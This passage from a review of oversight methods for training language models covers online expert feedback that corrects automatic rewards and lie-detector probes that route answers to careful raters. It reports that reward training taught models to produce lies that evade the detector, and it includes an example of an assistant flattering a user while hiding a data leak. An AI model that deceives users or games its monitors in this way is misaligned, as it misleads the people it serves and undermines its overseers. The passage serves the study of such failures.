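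A fixed dataset also can't adapt to the help that raters receive. A critic might find nearly every flaw in the dataset and still miss flaws in the output of a model trained to get past that critic.

### Fresh expert judgements during training

Experts can't judge every output in a training run, but they could judge a few thousand at the right moments. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models against an automatic reward while an expert graded samples of the newest outputs. They stopped training when the expert's grades began to fall, used the expert's written comments on the latest outputs to correct the reward, and then resumed.

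In one test, Ye and Benton trained a small Qwen model to write short stories. Training directly on the expert's grades for every story raised the model's score by 39 points on a 100-point scale. They measured how much of that gain other methods could achieve with less grading by the expert.

| Source of the training reward | Share of the full gain | Expert judgements, compared with grading every story |
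|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected automatic grader, stopped near its peak | 8% | Only to find the peak |
| Automatic grader with improved instructions | Up to 35% | One-fiftieth |
| Automatic grader retrained on expert comments, lighter version | About 80% | As few as one-twentieth |
| Automatic grader retrained on expert comments, fuller version | 100% | One-third |

With a larger model that planned research experiments, retraining the graders achieved the full gain with a tenth of the expert judgements. The expert's reasons were important, because a reward model that learned only from the scores went wrong within 200 training steps of every update. The retrained graders were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at regular intervals instead of waiting for quality to fall.

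Unlike most tests of help for raters, this one used outputs from a model under strong optimisation. However, the model was optimised against the automatic reward, and the "expert" was a stronger AI model whose grades were treated as correct. If the experts were human, their fresh judgements would keep the automatic reward close to the human rating, but they wouldn't reveal faults that the experts miss, and each update would build the same mistakes into the reward.

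### Lie detectors

Another proposal is to use the model's internal activity to decide which answers need a careful rater. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to use this activity to tell truthful answers from deceptive ones. In one example, an activist asks an assistant how well her protest is prepared, and the assistant has information that her personal data has leaked. A deceptive answer praises the preparations and leaves out the leak.

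Hollinsworth and colleagues used a lie detector to assign answers to two simulated raters. Flagged answers went to a careful, expensive rater, and the rest went to a cheap one. The cheap rater preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the careful rater preferred a flagged lie only 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then trained the language model against it.

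The detector was set to catch 99% of the lies in the rating data. After training, 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) were still lies that the detector missed, compared with 14% for the largest (405 billion). Even 14% is a lot for a detector that had missed only 1% of the lies in the rating data. The rater prefers undetected lies, so training on its choices favours lies that get past the detector.

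The false alarm rate depended on the detector's training data. When trained on matching data, a detector that caught 90% of lies flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. When trained on a different dataset, it flagged more than 30% for Qwen models. In one case where its training answers came from a different source than the answers it checked, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each false alarm takes up the careful rater's time. In a variant without the careful rater, the developer marks down every flagged answer. This kept undetected lies at a similar level but also penalises truthful answers.

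The optimisation in this experiment was moderate, because a penalty kept the trained model close to the original. Every comparison also paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, which made the task simpler than ordinary rating.

A lie detector also can't be expected to catch honest mistakes, and Wen and colleagues' similar probe mostly failed to detect their model's incorrect programs.
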